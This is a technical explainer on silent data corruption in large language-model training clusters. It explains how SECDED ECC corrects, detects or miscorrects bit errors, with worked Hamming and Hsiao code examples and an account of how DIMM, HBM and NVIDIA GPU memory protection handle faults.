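# ECC Memory and Silent Data Corruption in Large AI Training Runs

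## What is silent data corruption, and why do large training runs meet it?

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that computer hardware produces without raising any error signal, so the program carries on computing with it. It can happen in any computer, but it has become a particular concern for companies that train large language models, because one training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months and every chip contributes numbers to the same model. These chips, called accelerators, are processors such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) that do the arithmetic of training.

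Training clusters use error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits alongside the data. The type common in servers repairs any single wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detects any two. Operators nevertheless keep finding wrong numbers that no hardware alarm flagged. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state on the same cluster. In the first two runs, the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, spiked. Runs three and four went normally, but the spikes returned in runs five, six, eight and nine, at quite different points from before. A software bug would normally strike at the same point each time. The engineers halted training and took the suspect machines offline, and the cause proved to be silent data corruption (SDC).

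The hardware's own records are little help in such cases. Zheng and colleagues compared GPUs with confirmed SDC against healthy ones and found the same clock speeds, temperatures and status readings. The number of errors that ECC had logged showed no correlation with the corruption. They conclude that these incidents came from faulty calculation, not from memory. ECC checks only stored data, so it cannot catch errors that arise during computation or on unprotected communication paths (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*). This explains most of the corruption that ECC misses but perhaps not all of it, since Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced one incident at the same company to accelerator memory.

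### Four outcomes of a hardware fault

Reliability engineers distinguish a fault from an error. In *Computer Architecture Today*, AMD engineers Gurumurthi, Sridharan and Gurumurthy (2023) define a fault as a condition that keeps hardware from meeting its specification, and an error as the symptom of a fault. A chip can have a fault for years without producing an error.

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body, has published definitions of four possible outcomes: benign, corrected, detected but uncorrectable, and silent (cited in Tung, Huang and colleagues, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026). In *Computing's Hidden Menace* (2024), the OCP announced a joint effort on silent data corruption by Meta, Google, Intel, ARM, AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

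The effect of a hardware fault depends on both the fault and the protection where it occurs. If a bit changes in a memory cell and new data overwrites the cell before any program reads it, the fault is *benign* because the program's output is unchanged. A fault is also benign if a program reads the wrong value but its final output stays the same, which engineers call a masked error. If a program reads the cell and ECC restores the bit, the result is a *corrected* error. If two bits in the same word have changed, ECC can detect the error but not repair it. This is a *detected uncorrectable error*, and it usually stops the job. *Silent* data corruption occurs when the wrong bit is somewhere with no check, such as a circuit in the middle of a multiplication, and the program uses the wrong value without any warning.

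Defects in a GPU's logic often corrupt data silently. Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, introduced one permanent defect at a time, and ran 63 small test programs on it. About 25,000 of the simulated cases ended in silent corruption, while in about 28,000 the hardware reported an error or the program hung. The simulation doesn't measure how often real chips develop such defects, but it suggests that when a defect affects a program's outcome, the chance that an error report or a hang will reveal it is only slightly better than even.

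Silent corruption can still crash a program. In another ByteDance incident, a GPU error while preparing data for one part of the model caused a crash several operations later, when two blocks of data no longer matched in size. The line of code that crashed was correct, and Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug in such cases. The corruption still counts as silent because the hardware gave no warning. Gizopoulos, a computer architect at the University of Athens writing in *Computer Architecture Today*, dislikes the common phrase "SDC detection" because an error that has been detected is no longer silent. Most authors still use the phrase to mean that software caught an error the hardware missed.

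### Transient and permanent faults

A *transient fault* is a one-off disturbance of healthy hardware. Cosmic rays are the textbook cause. A high-energy particle flips a bit without damaging the device, so the same calculation comes out right a moment later. A *permanent fault* is a lasting defect in one device. Some defects date from manufacture and slip through factory testing. Others develop with use. According to the vendor analysis that Zheng and colleagues cite, repeated intensive computation gradually shifts the electrical resistance of the circuits until they make arithmetic errors.

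A permanent fault may cause errors only some of the time. The AMD engineers describe "marginal" defects that cause errors only at certain temperatures, voltages, clock frequencies or workloads. Some authors call these faults intermittent and put them in a separate category. Lei and colleagues count them as permanent, because the defect stays in the device and the errors recur there. They ran a small training program 50 times with identical settings on a GPU with a known defect, and the loss went wrong in only one run. Another GPU passed every offline test after a restart, then corrupted data again a month later.

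The distinction matters to operators because removing the device ends a permanent fault, while a particle strike leaves no faulty device to remove. Each incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed recurred on the same GPU. Terms vary, however. In describing how it keeps its AI hardware reliable, Meta (2025) uses "transient errors" for overheating and other load-dependent failures, which its monitoring can often catch, and lists silent errors separately.

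### Where a training run keeps its numbers

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and ECC treats memory as groups of bits called words, commonly of 64 bits each. A training server has two main kinds of memory. Its central processor uses DIMMs, plug-in circuit boards that carry rows of memory chips. Each accelerator uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the accelerator's processor so that data can move between them quickly. HBM holds nearly all the numbers that training works on. The DIMMs mostly hold text on its way to the accelerators and copies of the model on their way to disk.

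A model with 100 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes up 200 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Training needs 4 to 10 times as much memory as the weights alone, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the data traffic of training. One accelerator has tens or at best hundreds of gigabytes, so a large model has to be split across many of them.

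### One training step

Training repeats a cycle called a step many thousands of times. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the accelerators run a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model's layers, mostly by multiplying matrices. Each layer outputs a block of numbers called activations, and the program computes the loss from the last layer's output. The tokens, weights and activations must all be correct during this pass.

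The backward pass then works from the loss back to the first layer and computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed. The calculation reuses activations from the forward pass, so these must stay intact in the meantime, as must the gradients. Because a full batch seldom fits into memory, each accelerator usually processes several smaller portions in turn and adds up their gradients. *The Life of a Token* gives an example with a small model of about 128 million weights on eight GPUs. Each batch has 524,288 tokens, and each GPU processes two portions of 32,768 tokens before the weights are updated.

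At that point each of the eight GPUs holds a different gradient, computed from its own share of the text. The next operation, the all-reduce, sums these gradients, each 256 megabytes in the example, and returns the same total to every GPU. Both the gradients and the total must be correct, because every GPU will apply that total to its own copy of the model. If they are not, according to Meta, the accelerators exchange corrupted gradients as if they were true values. When a model is too big for one accelerator, engineers also divide up the layers, or the matrices within a layer, and then activations travel between chips as well, several times per layer in the basic scheme.

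Clipping comes next. The program computes the overall size of the gradient, its norm ‖g‖, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a limit c, the program shrinks the whole gradient in proportion:

g ← g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

Altenbernd and colleagues use a limit of 1.0 in their experiments. The norm must also be correct, because this one number scales every entry of the gradient.

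The optimizer then updates the weights. The widely used Adam optimizer, and its variant AdamW, keep two running averages for each weight w, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the general size of the updates, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formulas leave out a correction for the first steps and a term that slowly shrinks the weights. Altenbernd and colleagues set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.999. The averages m and v are the optimizer state, and each contains as many numbers as the model has weights (*Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems*, 2025). Activations and gradients are replaced at each step, while weights and optimizer state carry over from one step to the next until the run ends.

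The program also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which training can resume after a failure. *GoCkpt* (2025) describes these as one versioned snapshot, because the weights from one step belong with the optimizer state from the same step. An error saved in a checkpoint returns whenever training restarts from it.

### How the numbers are stored

Computers store most of these values in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. The bits of a number fall into three fields. The sign is one bit. The exponent sets the scale as a power of two. The fraction (also called the mantissa) supplies the digits. For ordinary values the formula is

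value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

where "1.fraction" means a binary number that starts with 1 and continues with the fraction bits. The number 6.5, for instance, equals 1.625 × 2². Its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 129, and its fraction bits are 101 followed by zeros, since 0.625 is 1/2 + 1/8. Two exponent codes have special uses. All zeros marks zero and extremely small numbers, and all ones marks infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero.

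The two formats that matter most in training differ only in the length of the fraction:

| Format | Total bits | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Numbers per 64-bit word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 2 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

BF16 and FP32 have the same exponent field, so both reach up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. BF16 is much coarser, storing 0.1 as 0.10009765625, and its rounding can shift an ordinary value by up to about 0.4 per cent. Training tolerates this well. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) found that models in several fields reached the same results with BF16 as with FP32, in the same number of iterations and without retuning.

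BF16 is now the most common format in language-model training, according to *ZipCCL* (2026), and most communication between accelerators uses it. Training runs still tend to add up gradients and update weights in FP32, because rounding in BF16 would lose small contributions. On the GPU that Tung and colleagues simulated, even a BF16 matrix multiplication uses both formats, since the matrix units take BF16 inputs and keep the running sums in FP32. A single training step therefore converts the same quantities between the two formats and passes them through memory that has ECC and arithmetic circuits that often have no comparable check.

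### Why scale matters

Suppose a device has one transient silent error every hundred years on average, a figure invented for illustration. The owner of one such device will almost certainly never see an error, but 10,000 of them together will produce one about every three and a half days, or roughly 25 in a 90-day run. In general, n devices that each have an error rate of r per hour will produce about n × r × T errors in T hours.

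Permanent faults need a different calculation, because a few bad devices cause nearly all the errors. If one device in 5,000 had such a fault, a server with eight GPUs would have a 0.16 per cent chance of containing a defective device. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would contain two on average, with only about a 14 per cent chance of containing none.

A single error can also affect more devices in a larger run. When ten thousand accelerators train a model, they take each step together, and the all-reduce mixes a faulty one's output into every device's copy of the model. A faulty web server in a fleet of the same size spoils only its own answers, because the servers handle separate requests.

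Long runs make the problem worse, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrainSDC*. They allow more time for errors, and servers can also become faulty during the run. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed tests for SDC. Some had passed the same kind of test earlier and began to fail only after use in training. The provider can test a server only while no customer is using it, so a machine that degrades early in a run of several months may keep producing wrong numbers until the run ends.

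How often silent data corruption happens is hard to establish, and Gizopoulos warns against exaggerating it. He thinks the problem is real but will not "break computing". He notes that the number of defective chips is not the number of wrong results, because a defective chip produces errors only when a program uses the faulty circuit while the defect is active. Operators can count the defective chips they have caught, but he asks how to measure the errors themselves, since they are silent.

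## How does ECC correct one wrong bit, detect two, and fail on three?

The code in most server memory is based on the work of Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes two relay computers that the laboratories had built for the Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army site. Together the machines had 8,900 relays, and two or three failed on a typical day. Self-checking circuits detected these failures, so the machines didn't output wrong results. But the computers ran unattended at night and at weekends, and a detected failure often halted the calculation with nobody there to restart it. A detected uncorrectable error does much the same to a training job today. Hamming wanted a code that would let the machine correct the error and continue.

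### Finding the wrong bit

The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra bit set so that the whole group contains an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the number of ones becomes odd, which shows that there is an error but not where. If two bits flip, the number is even again and the error goes undetected.

Once the position of a wrong bit is known, the repair is trivial, because a wrong 0 can only be a 1. Suppose a word has k data bits and r check bits. Each check either passes or fails, so r checks have 2^r possible outcomes between them. The code needs a separate outcome for an error in each of the k + r positions, since check bits can flip too, and one more for no error at all:

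2^r ≥ k + r + 1

Six check bits are too few for 64 data bits, because 2⁶ is 64 and the right-hand side is 71. Seven are enough, because 2⁷ is 128 and the right-hand side is 72.

Hamming assigned the checks so that their results give the position of a wrong bit. He numbered the positions from 1 and wrote each number in binary. The first check covers every position whose last binary digit is 1 (1, 3, 5, 7 and so on), the second covers those whose second-last digit is 1 (2, 3, 6, 7 and so on), and later checks continue the pattern. Positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and the later powers of two hold the check bits, because each is covered by only one check. When one bit flips, the checks that fail are those matching the 1s in its position number. Writing 1 for each failed check and 0 for each passed one, from right to left, therefore gives the position in binary. Hamming called this the "checking number",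 and engineers now call it the syndrome.

This code corrects any single error but fails on two, because the failed checks then point to a third position that was correct. Hamming added one more parity bit that covers the entire word. One flip makes the total number of ones odd and two flips leave it even, so the decoder can tell the two cases apart. A 64-bit word now needs eight check bits instead of seven, which makes 72 stored bits and 12.5 per cent extra storage. This code is called SECDED, short for single-error correction, double-error detection. For example, the standard ECC module for DDR4 memory transfers 64 data bits and 8 check bits at a time, and most processors apply SECDED to them (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Cerberus*).

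The same rule gives the cost for other word lengths:

| Data bits | Check bits for SECDED | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 16 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 32 | 7 | 21.9% |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 128 | 9 | 7.0% |

Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits, but ECC can correct only one wrong bit in a word of any length. Hamming illustrated the danger of long words with simple parity and a word long enough to contain one wrong bit on average. About 37 per cent of such words have no error, and about 18 per cent have exactly two, which parity misses.

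### An eight-bit example

Four data bits, such as 1011, are enough to show the whole mechanism. They go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits go into positions 1, 2 and 4.

The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The data bits there are 1, 0 and 1, already an even number of ones, so position 1 gets a 0. The second covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, where the data bits are 1, 1 and 1, so position 2 gets a 1. The third covers positions 4 to 7, where the data bits are 0, 1 and 1, so position 4 gets a 0. Positions 1 to 7 now read 0110011. That word has four ones, so the overall parity bit in position 8 is 0.

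When the processor asks for the data, the memory controller (the circuit that handles traffic between processor and memory) repeats all four checks. The table shows what happens if zero, one, two or three bits have flipped in the meantime.

| Positions that flipped | Positions 1 to 7 as read | Syndrome | Number of ones | Decoder's action | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110011 | 0 | Even | None | 1011 |
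| 5 | 0110111 | 5 | Odd | Flips position 5 | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 0110101 | 3 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | None |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0110100 | 4 | Odd | Flips position 4 | 1100 |

If the bit at position 5 is wrong, the first and third checks fail and the second passes. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, from the third check to the first, gives 101, which is 5 in binary. The decoder then flips the bit at position 5, which corrects the data.

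With positions 5 and 6 wrong, the syndrome is 3, even though position 3 is correct. A decoder without the overall parity bit would flip position 3 and output 0101, a valid word for the number 5. With the parity bit, a single flip would make the number of ones odd. Here it is even, so the decoder reports an uncorrectable error instead.

With three positions wrong, only the third check fails, so the syndrome is 4, and the number of ones is odd. A single flip in position 4 would have produced the same results, so the decoder flips position 4, delivers 1100 and logs a corrected error, just as it would for a genuine repair. The program receives 12 instead of 11, an error called a miscorrection.

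The decoder cannot avoid it by looking harder at the word. Write the stored word as c, the pattern of flipped bits as e, and the checks as a matrix H with one row per check. All arithmetic is on single bits, so that 1 + 1 = 0. A correctly stored word passes every check, which means Hc = 0. The controller reads c + e and computes

s = H(c + e) = Hc + He = He

The syndrome s depends only on the error, so the same decoder works for any data. A 72-bit word has 2⁷² possible error patterns but only 2⁸ syndromes, so each syndrome corresponds to 2⁶⁴ different patterns. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) points out that the number of errors does not enter the calculation. Designers build the decoder to assume the fewest wrong bits that would produce the syndrome, which is the right choice as long as small errors are much more common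 than large ones.

### Minimum distance

Hamming also explained these limits geometrically. The distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ. A codeword is a word that passes all its checks, and a code's minimum distance is the smallest distance between any two codewords.

If the minimum distance is 3, a codeword with one flipped bit is at distance 1 from the original and at least 2 from every other codeword, so the decoder can correct it by choosing the nearest codeword. Each codeword therefore has its own set of n + 1 words, made up of itself and the n words one flip away, and no two sets overlap. There are 2ⁿ words in total, so there can be at most 2ⁿ / (n + 1) codewords. This is the earlier inequality in another form, and it proves that no code can correct every single-bit error with fewer check bits than it requires.

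The overall parity bit raises the code's minimum distance from 3 to 4. If two codewords differ in three positions, one has an odd number of ones and the other an even number, so their parity bits also differ, making four differences.

With a minimum distance of 4, a word with one error still has a unique nearest codeword, so the decoder can correct it. A word with two errors may be equally close to the original and to other codewords, so the decoder can detect the error but can't tell which codeword is right. Three errors can leave a word one flip away from the wrong codeword, and the decoder then flips that bit and returns the wrong data. Four errors can turn one codeword into another, and every check then passes.

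ECC fails on three errors because it corrects single ones. A decoder that only detected errors could use the same 72 bits to catch every triple error, because codewords differ in at least 4 bits and three flips cannot turn one into another. Hamming described this tradeoff between correction and detection in 1950. Memory designers choose correction because single errors are far more common, and a server that stopped at every one of them would be of little use.

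### Hsiao's version

Much of today's SECDED memory uses a variant of the code that Mu-Yue Hsiao of IBM devised around 1970, mainly for speed. Hamming's overall parity bit depends on every bit in the word, so computing it takes a large tree of circuits, and every read has to wait for the slowest check. The code in the patent *Optimum Apparatus And Method For Check Bit Generation And Error Detection* (Hsiao and Kolankowsky, 1971) drops this check and spreads its work over the others.

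This code puts every bit of the 72-bit word into an odd number of check groups. Each of the eight check bits belongs to one group. There are 56 ways to choose three groups out of eight, so 56 of the data bits belong to three groups each, and the remaining eight data bits belong to five. Each group then has 27 bits. Three-input circuits can check 27 bits in three layers, since 3³ is 27, but would need four layers to check all 72.

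The odd numbers also replace the overall parity bit. One wrong bit makes an odd number of checks fail. For two wrong bits, the two odd numbers add up to an even one, and any group that contains both bits passes again, which removes two failures at a time. The number of failed checks therefore stays even. It cannot be zero, because no two bits belong to the same set of groups. The decoder needs only to see whether the number of failed checks is odd or even, and the 256 possible syndromes fall out as follows:

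| Failed checks | Syndromes | Decoder's action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Delivers the data as clean |
| Odd number, matching one of the 72 bits | 72 | Flips that bit and logs a corrected error |
| Odd number, matching no bit | 56 | Reports an uncorrectable error |
| Even number, two or more | 127 | Reports an uncorrectable error |

Hsiao and Kolankowsky's decoder treats every even result as a double error. They justified this by assuming that errors are statistically independent, which makes four or six wrong bits in one word very unlikely.

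### How often larger errors get through

If a fault scrambles a word so thoroughly that all 256 syndromes are equally likely, the decoder accepts the word as clean for one syndrome and "repairs" it for 72 others. It therefore passes on a scrambled word as valid 73 times in 256, or 28.5 per cent of the time.

The rate is well above the average for odd numbers of wrong bits and well below it for even numbers. An odd number always gives one of the 128 odd syndromes, of which 72 lead to a repair, so about 56 per cent of these errors end in miscorrection. An even number gives one of the other 128, and the decoder treats only the zero syndrome as error-free, so about 0.8 per cent of these errors go undetected. SECDED is therefore much more likely to return wrong data with three wrong bits than with four.

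These estimates treat the syndrome as random, which is only roughly true of a small error in a particular code. Thunig, Borchert and colleagues, in *Hybrid Hardware/Software Detection of Multi-Bit Upsets in Memory*, checked them by simulating every possible error of three to eight bits in Hsiao's 72-bit code:

| Wrong bits | Miscorrected | Reported as uncorrectable | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
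| 3 | 56.45% | 43.55% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 99.18% | 0.82% |
| 5 | 56.23% | 43.77% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 99.22% | 0.78% |
| 7 | 56.25% | 43.75% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 99.22% | 0.78% |

The random estimate is very good. Thunig and colleagues also report that their results for three and four wrong bits agree with those Hsiao published in 1970.

The three-bit miscorrection rate also determines the share of four-bit errors that go undetected. The decoder miscorrects 56.45 per cent of the 59,640 possible three-bit errors in a 72-bit word, each time by flipping the one bit among the remaining 69 that completes a wrong codeword. If a fourth random flip hits that same bit before the read, the decoder finds no error. The chance of that is 1 in 69, and dividing 56.45 per cent by 69 gives an undetected rate of 0.82 per cent for four-bit errors.

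The way designers assign the checks affects how many triple errors a code miscorrects. Hsiao and Kolankowsky wrote that their design was more likely to detect triple errors than the conventional Hamming code, though their patent has no figure for this. If Hamming's scheme uses the first 71 position numbers plus the overall parity bit, it miscorrects about 76 per cent of triple errors, compared with 56 per cent for Hsiao's code. Consecutive numbering leaves the unused syndromes at the top of the range, where the syndromes of triple errors seldom fall. The code in the eight-bit example has no unused odd syndromes, so it miscorrects every triple error.

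Whether a miscorrection counts as silent is partly a matter of definition, since the hardware does log it. Kim and colleagues put miscorrected and undetected errors in separate categories but count both as silent data corruption. That is sensible, because the only signal is a log entry recording a successful correction. A miscorrection also adds a fourth wrong bit to the 72-bit word. The 64 data bits can hold four BF16 numbers, so one miscorrection may damage several of them.

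The log entry is still useful even when the repair is wrong, because at least one check in Hsiao's code fails for practically every error of up to eight bits. Thunig and colleagues used this signal to build a software check. Their program keeps a checksum (here a running sum) of each block of data and updates it with every write. It recomputes the checksum from the data only after the memory controller reports a corrected error. If the two sums disagree, the correction was false. They tested the method on seven small benchmark programs with a million simulated three-bit errors per version. It cut the number of silent miscorrections by 98.5 per cent and made the programs execute 29 per cent more instructions. They also simulated the ECC hardware, so the method has yet to be tested with a real memory controller.

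### Independent errors and clustered ones

The miscorrection rate of 56 per cent applies only to words that already have three wrong bits. If errors were independent, there would be almost no such words. Let p be the probability that any one bit flips between a write and the next read. A 72-bit word then has two wrong bits with a probability of about 2,556p² and three with a probability of about 59,640p³. If p were one in a billion, a value invented for illustration, the hardware would report about 76 million double errors for every triple error that it miscorrected, and an operator would have replaced the memory long before the first silent error.

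SECDED is therefore weakest against faults that flip several bits of the same word at once. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* describes an experiment that exposed a data-centre GPU's HBM to a neutron beam. The multi-bit errors clustered in particular places, which the researchers attribute to the physical layout of the memory. Codes designed around those clusters lowered the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED. The percentages for random errors don't apply directly to clustered errors, because a given fault tends to produce the same few patterns repeatedly, and a code may catch nearly all of those patterns or very few.

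A second decoder can create the same problem. Many newer memory chips have a small code called on-die ECC, which repairs one wrong bit inside the chip before the data leaves it. If two bits are wrong, this inner code can miscorrect and flip a third. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on an inner code of this kind combined with SECDED in the memory controller. The inner code turned about 45 per cent of double errors into triple errors, and SECDED then miscorrected about 55 per cent of those. Together, the two codes let roughly a quarter of double errors through, although SECDED alone would have detected every one. SECDED's guarantee still held, because it applies to the word that reaches the controller, and that word already had three wrong bits.

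DDR5, the successor to DDR4, limits the damage from a miscorrection by requiring on-die decoders to confine it to a small region, typically 16 bits. A stronger outer code, of the kind that can survive the failure of a whole memory chip, can then repair it.

### Scrubbing

Even independent errors can build up in a word that goes unread for a long time. A single flipped bit does no harm if it is repaired before a second one flips, and scrubbing ensures that it is. The memory controller reads a word, corrects any single error, and writes the corrected word back. Some systems do this continuously in the background (patrol scrubbing), and some do it when an error is detected during a normal read (demand scrubbing). Without the write-back, the processor would receive the right data, but the wrong bit would stay in memory.

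A short calculation shows how much this helps. Let λ be the rate at which each bit flips, T the time between scrubs and L the length of the training run. During one interval, a word collects two flips with a probability of about 2,556(λT)², and the run contains L/T intervals. The expected numbers of double and triple errors per word are therefore

double errors ≈ 2,556 λ²TL

triple errors ≈ 59,640 λ³T²L

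Scrubbing once a day instead of once every 90 days reduces double errors by a factor of 90 and triple errors, which SECDED handles worst, by a factor of 8,100.

Much of the data in a training run gets a similar benefit without scrubbing, because each step overwrites the activations, gradients, weights and optimizer state, and every write stores new data with new check bits. Scrubbing matters more for words that stay unchanged for hours or days, such as program code.

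Scrubbing doesn't help when several bits in a word flip at once, because the word never has just one error to repair. It also can't repair a defective cell. If a cell is stuck at 0, any word that should have a 1 there comes back with one error however often the controller rewrites it. The stuck cell already accounts for the one error the code can correct, so one more flip makes a double error and two more make a triple. Blaum (1985) calculated the average lifetime of a SECDED memory and analysed what scrubbing adds when permanent and temporary faults occur together. He also compared two other ways to extend a memory's life, adding rows of spare chips and using a code that corrects two errors per word.

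### Where the guarantee begins and ends

SECDED's guarantee applies only from when the memory controller computes the check bits for a write until it tests them on a read. The check bits travel with the data, so the guarantee covers the wires to and from the memory chips as well as the cells. But the controller tests a word only when it reads it back. As Kim and colleagues point out, an error on the way into memory is therefore stored unnoticed, and another bit in the same word may flip before the next read.

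The code offers no protection outside that stretch. Suppose a faulty multiplier should have produced the earlier data, 1011, but produced 1100 instead. The controller computes check bits for 1100, and the memory stores 0111100 with a parity bit of 0. This is the same word that the miscorrection left behind earlier, and it is a valid codeword, so all the checks pass on every later read. A stronger code would not help, because even one that repaired ten wrong bits would preserve the wrong product. A GPU that calculates wrongly can therefore have no ECC errors on record, which is why the error logs at ByteDance did not help.

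## How is the memory of training accelerators protected, and can an error still get through?

Training servers keep check bits for both their DIMMs and their HBM. A DIMM spreads each word over many chips, so a strong enough code can rebuild the data even if one chip fails completely. HBM stores each word in a single chip, which makes this kind of repair impractical.

### Server DIMMs

A DDR4 server module has 72 data wires, one for each bit of a SECDED word. Processors usually read 64 bytes at a time, so the module sends eight words in a row. On a module with 18 chips, each chip supplies four bits of every word.

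If one of these chips fails, up to four bits of a word can be wrong at once, which gives 15 possible error patterns. SECDED repairs the four patterns with one wrong bit and reports the six with two. It may miscorrect the four with three wrong bits and miss the one with four.

IBM tackled this problem in the 1990s with Chipkill, a name engineers now use for any scheme that survives the loss of a whole chip. One way is to put each bit of a 72-bit word on a different chip. If a chip fails, each word loses only one bit, which SECDED can repair, but every access needs 72 chips.

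A symbol code gets the same protection from 18 chips. It treats all the bits that one chip contributes as a single unit, called a symbol. Suppose the controller combines two successive words, so that each chip supplies eight bits. That makes 18 symbols, 16 for data and 2 for checking, with the same 12.5 per cent overhead as SECDED. Each position has its own constant, x₁ to x₁₈, and the controller computes two sums when it reads the data. Both sums are zero for a correct word, so they depend only on the errors e₁ to e₁₈:

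s₀ = e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₈

s₁ = x₁e₁ + x₂e₂ + … + x₁₈e₁₈

In this arithmetic, adding, multiplying or dividing eight-bit symbols always gives another eight-bit symbol. If only chip 5 is faulty, s₀ equals e₅ and s₁ equals x₅e₅. So s₀ gives the bits to flip, and s₁/s₀ gives x₅, which identifies the chip. The repair works whether the chip got one bit wrong or all eight.

If two chips are faulty, the ratio usually matches none of the 18 positions, and the controller reports an uncorrectable error. In 16 of 255 cases (6.3 per cent), the ratio matches one of the 16 healthy chips, and the controller damages that chip's data as well. Codes with more check symbols make this rarer.

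DDR5 modules have two independent channels, each with 32 data bits and 8 check bits, so the module has 80 data wires instead of 72. Each channel sends 64 bytes of data in 16 transfers. With four-bit chips, a channel has eight data chips and two check chips, which is enough for the kind of symbol code described above.

Every DDR5 chip also has on-die ECC. It can't protect data on the wires, because the chip doesn't send the check bits out with the data. The chip doesn't normally report the errors it corrects, so operators may not notice that it is deteriorating until its errors exceed what on-die ECC can fix.

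Uncorrectable errors in server memory are rare. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (2024) analyses logs from MareNostum 3, a supercomputer in Barcelona with older DDR3 memory. The logs contain 4.5 million corrected errors and 71 uncorrected ones, or about one uncorrected error per 28 million gigabyte-hours of use.

### HBM

An HBM stack consists of several memory chips, called dies, on top of a base die that handles communication. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias run through the stack. The layout of a word looks similar to that of a DIMM. *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) mentions, for example, that Intel's HBM2 controller stores 8 check bits with every 64 data bits and uses SECDED. The paper adds that HBM usually has weaker error-correcting codes than ordinary server memory because of cost and complexity.

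A GPU fetches each block of data from a single die. If that die fails, every symbol in the word may be wrong, and no other chip holds any part of it. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* therefore describes whole-chip correction on GPUs as expensive and impractical.

Designers could spread a longer code over many blocks, but *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) describes two problems with this. The first is that small accesses become inefficient. A program that needs only 32 bytes may have to read the entire codeword, and a small write may require the controller to read the codeword, change it and write it back. The second is that the decoder must find the wrong symbols before it can repair them, which requires a lot of chip area and power at several terabytes per second. Training mostly moves large blocks in sequence, so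 the decoder is probably the bigger obstacle for training.

HBM3 added a symbol code to the stack itself. According to AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory*, these stacks have on-die Reed–Solomon codes, a common family of symbol codes. They can also repair faulty cells and scrub themselves automatically.

NVIDIA's A100 uses HBM2e, and its successor, the H100, uses HBM3. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that SECDED protects the memory and caches on both. Older GPUs had gaps in the protection of their on-chip storage. On the K20X, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU of the early 2010s, SECDED covered the registers and most caches, but one read-only cache had only parity.

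NVIDIA has published more about what happens when its error-correcting code fails than about the code itself. NVIDIA (2022) lists single-bit correction and a 10 per cent improvement in the coverage of otherwise uncorrectable errors, but doesn't describe how the hardware arranges or decodes a word. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often an A100 or H100 would miscorrect a given multi-bit error, and can use the figures for Hsiao's code only as a guide.

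### After an uncorrectable error

On NVIDIA's Volta GPUs, the generation before the A100, an uncorrectable error affected every program running on the chip. The A100 and H100 limit the damage in three ways, which NVIDIA describes in the same note:

- *Error containment* ends the program that ran into the bad data, so that the wrong values don't spread. Other programs on the GPU continue.
- *Dynamic page offlining* marks the affected block of memory as unusable, and the driver stops giving it to programs.
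- *Row remapping* replaces the faulty row of cells with a spare one. The change is permanent but takes effect only when an operator resets the GPU.

A GPU can remap at most 512 rows in total, and at most eight rows per bank (one of the grids of cells that make up a die) for uncorrectable errors. If a remapping attempt would exceed either limit, or involves a row that the GPU has already replaced, the GPU may qualify for return to NVIDIA. Two single-bit errors at the same address also trigger remapping, even though ECC can correct each of them.

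NVIDIA adds a feature called RAS Repair on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, though possibly not on every Blackwell GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs*. During diagnostics, NVIDIA can also programme a fuse that permanently switches off a faulty HBM3 channel, so the rest of the GPU stays in service. Phoronix's *Linux 6.9 Adding AMD MI300 Row Retirement Support For Problematic HBM Memory* reports a similar feature for AMD's MI300 accelerator, driver support for retiring a whole memory row after an error.

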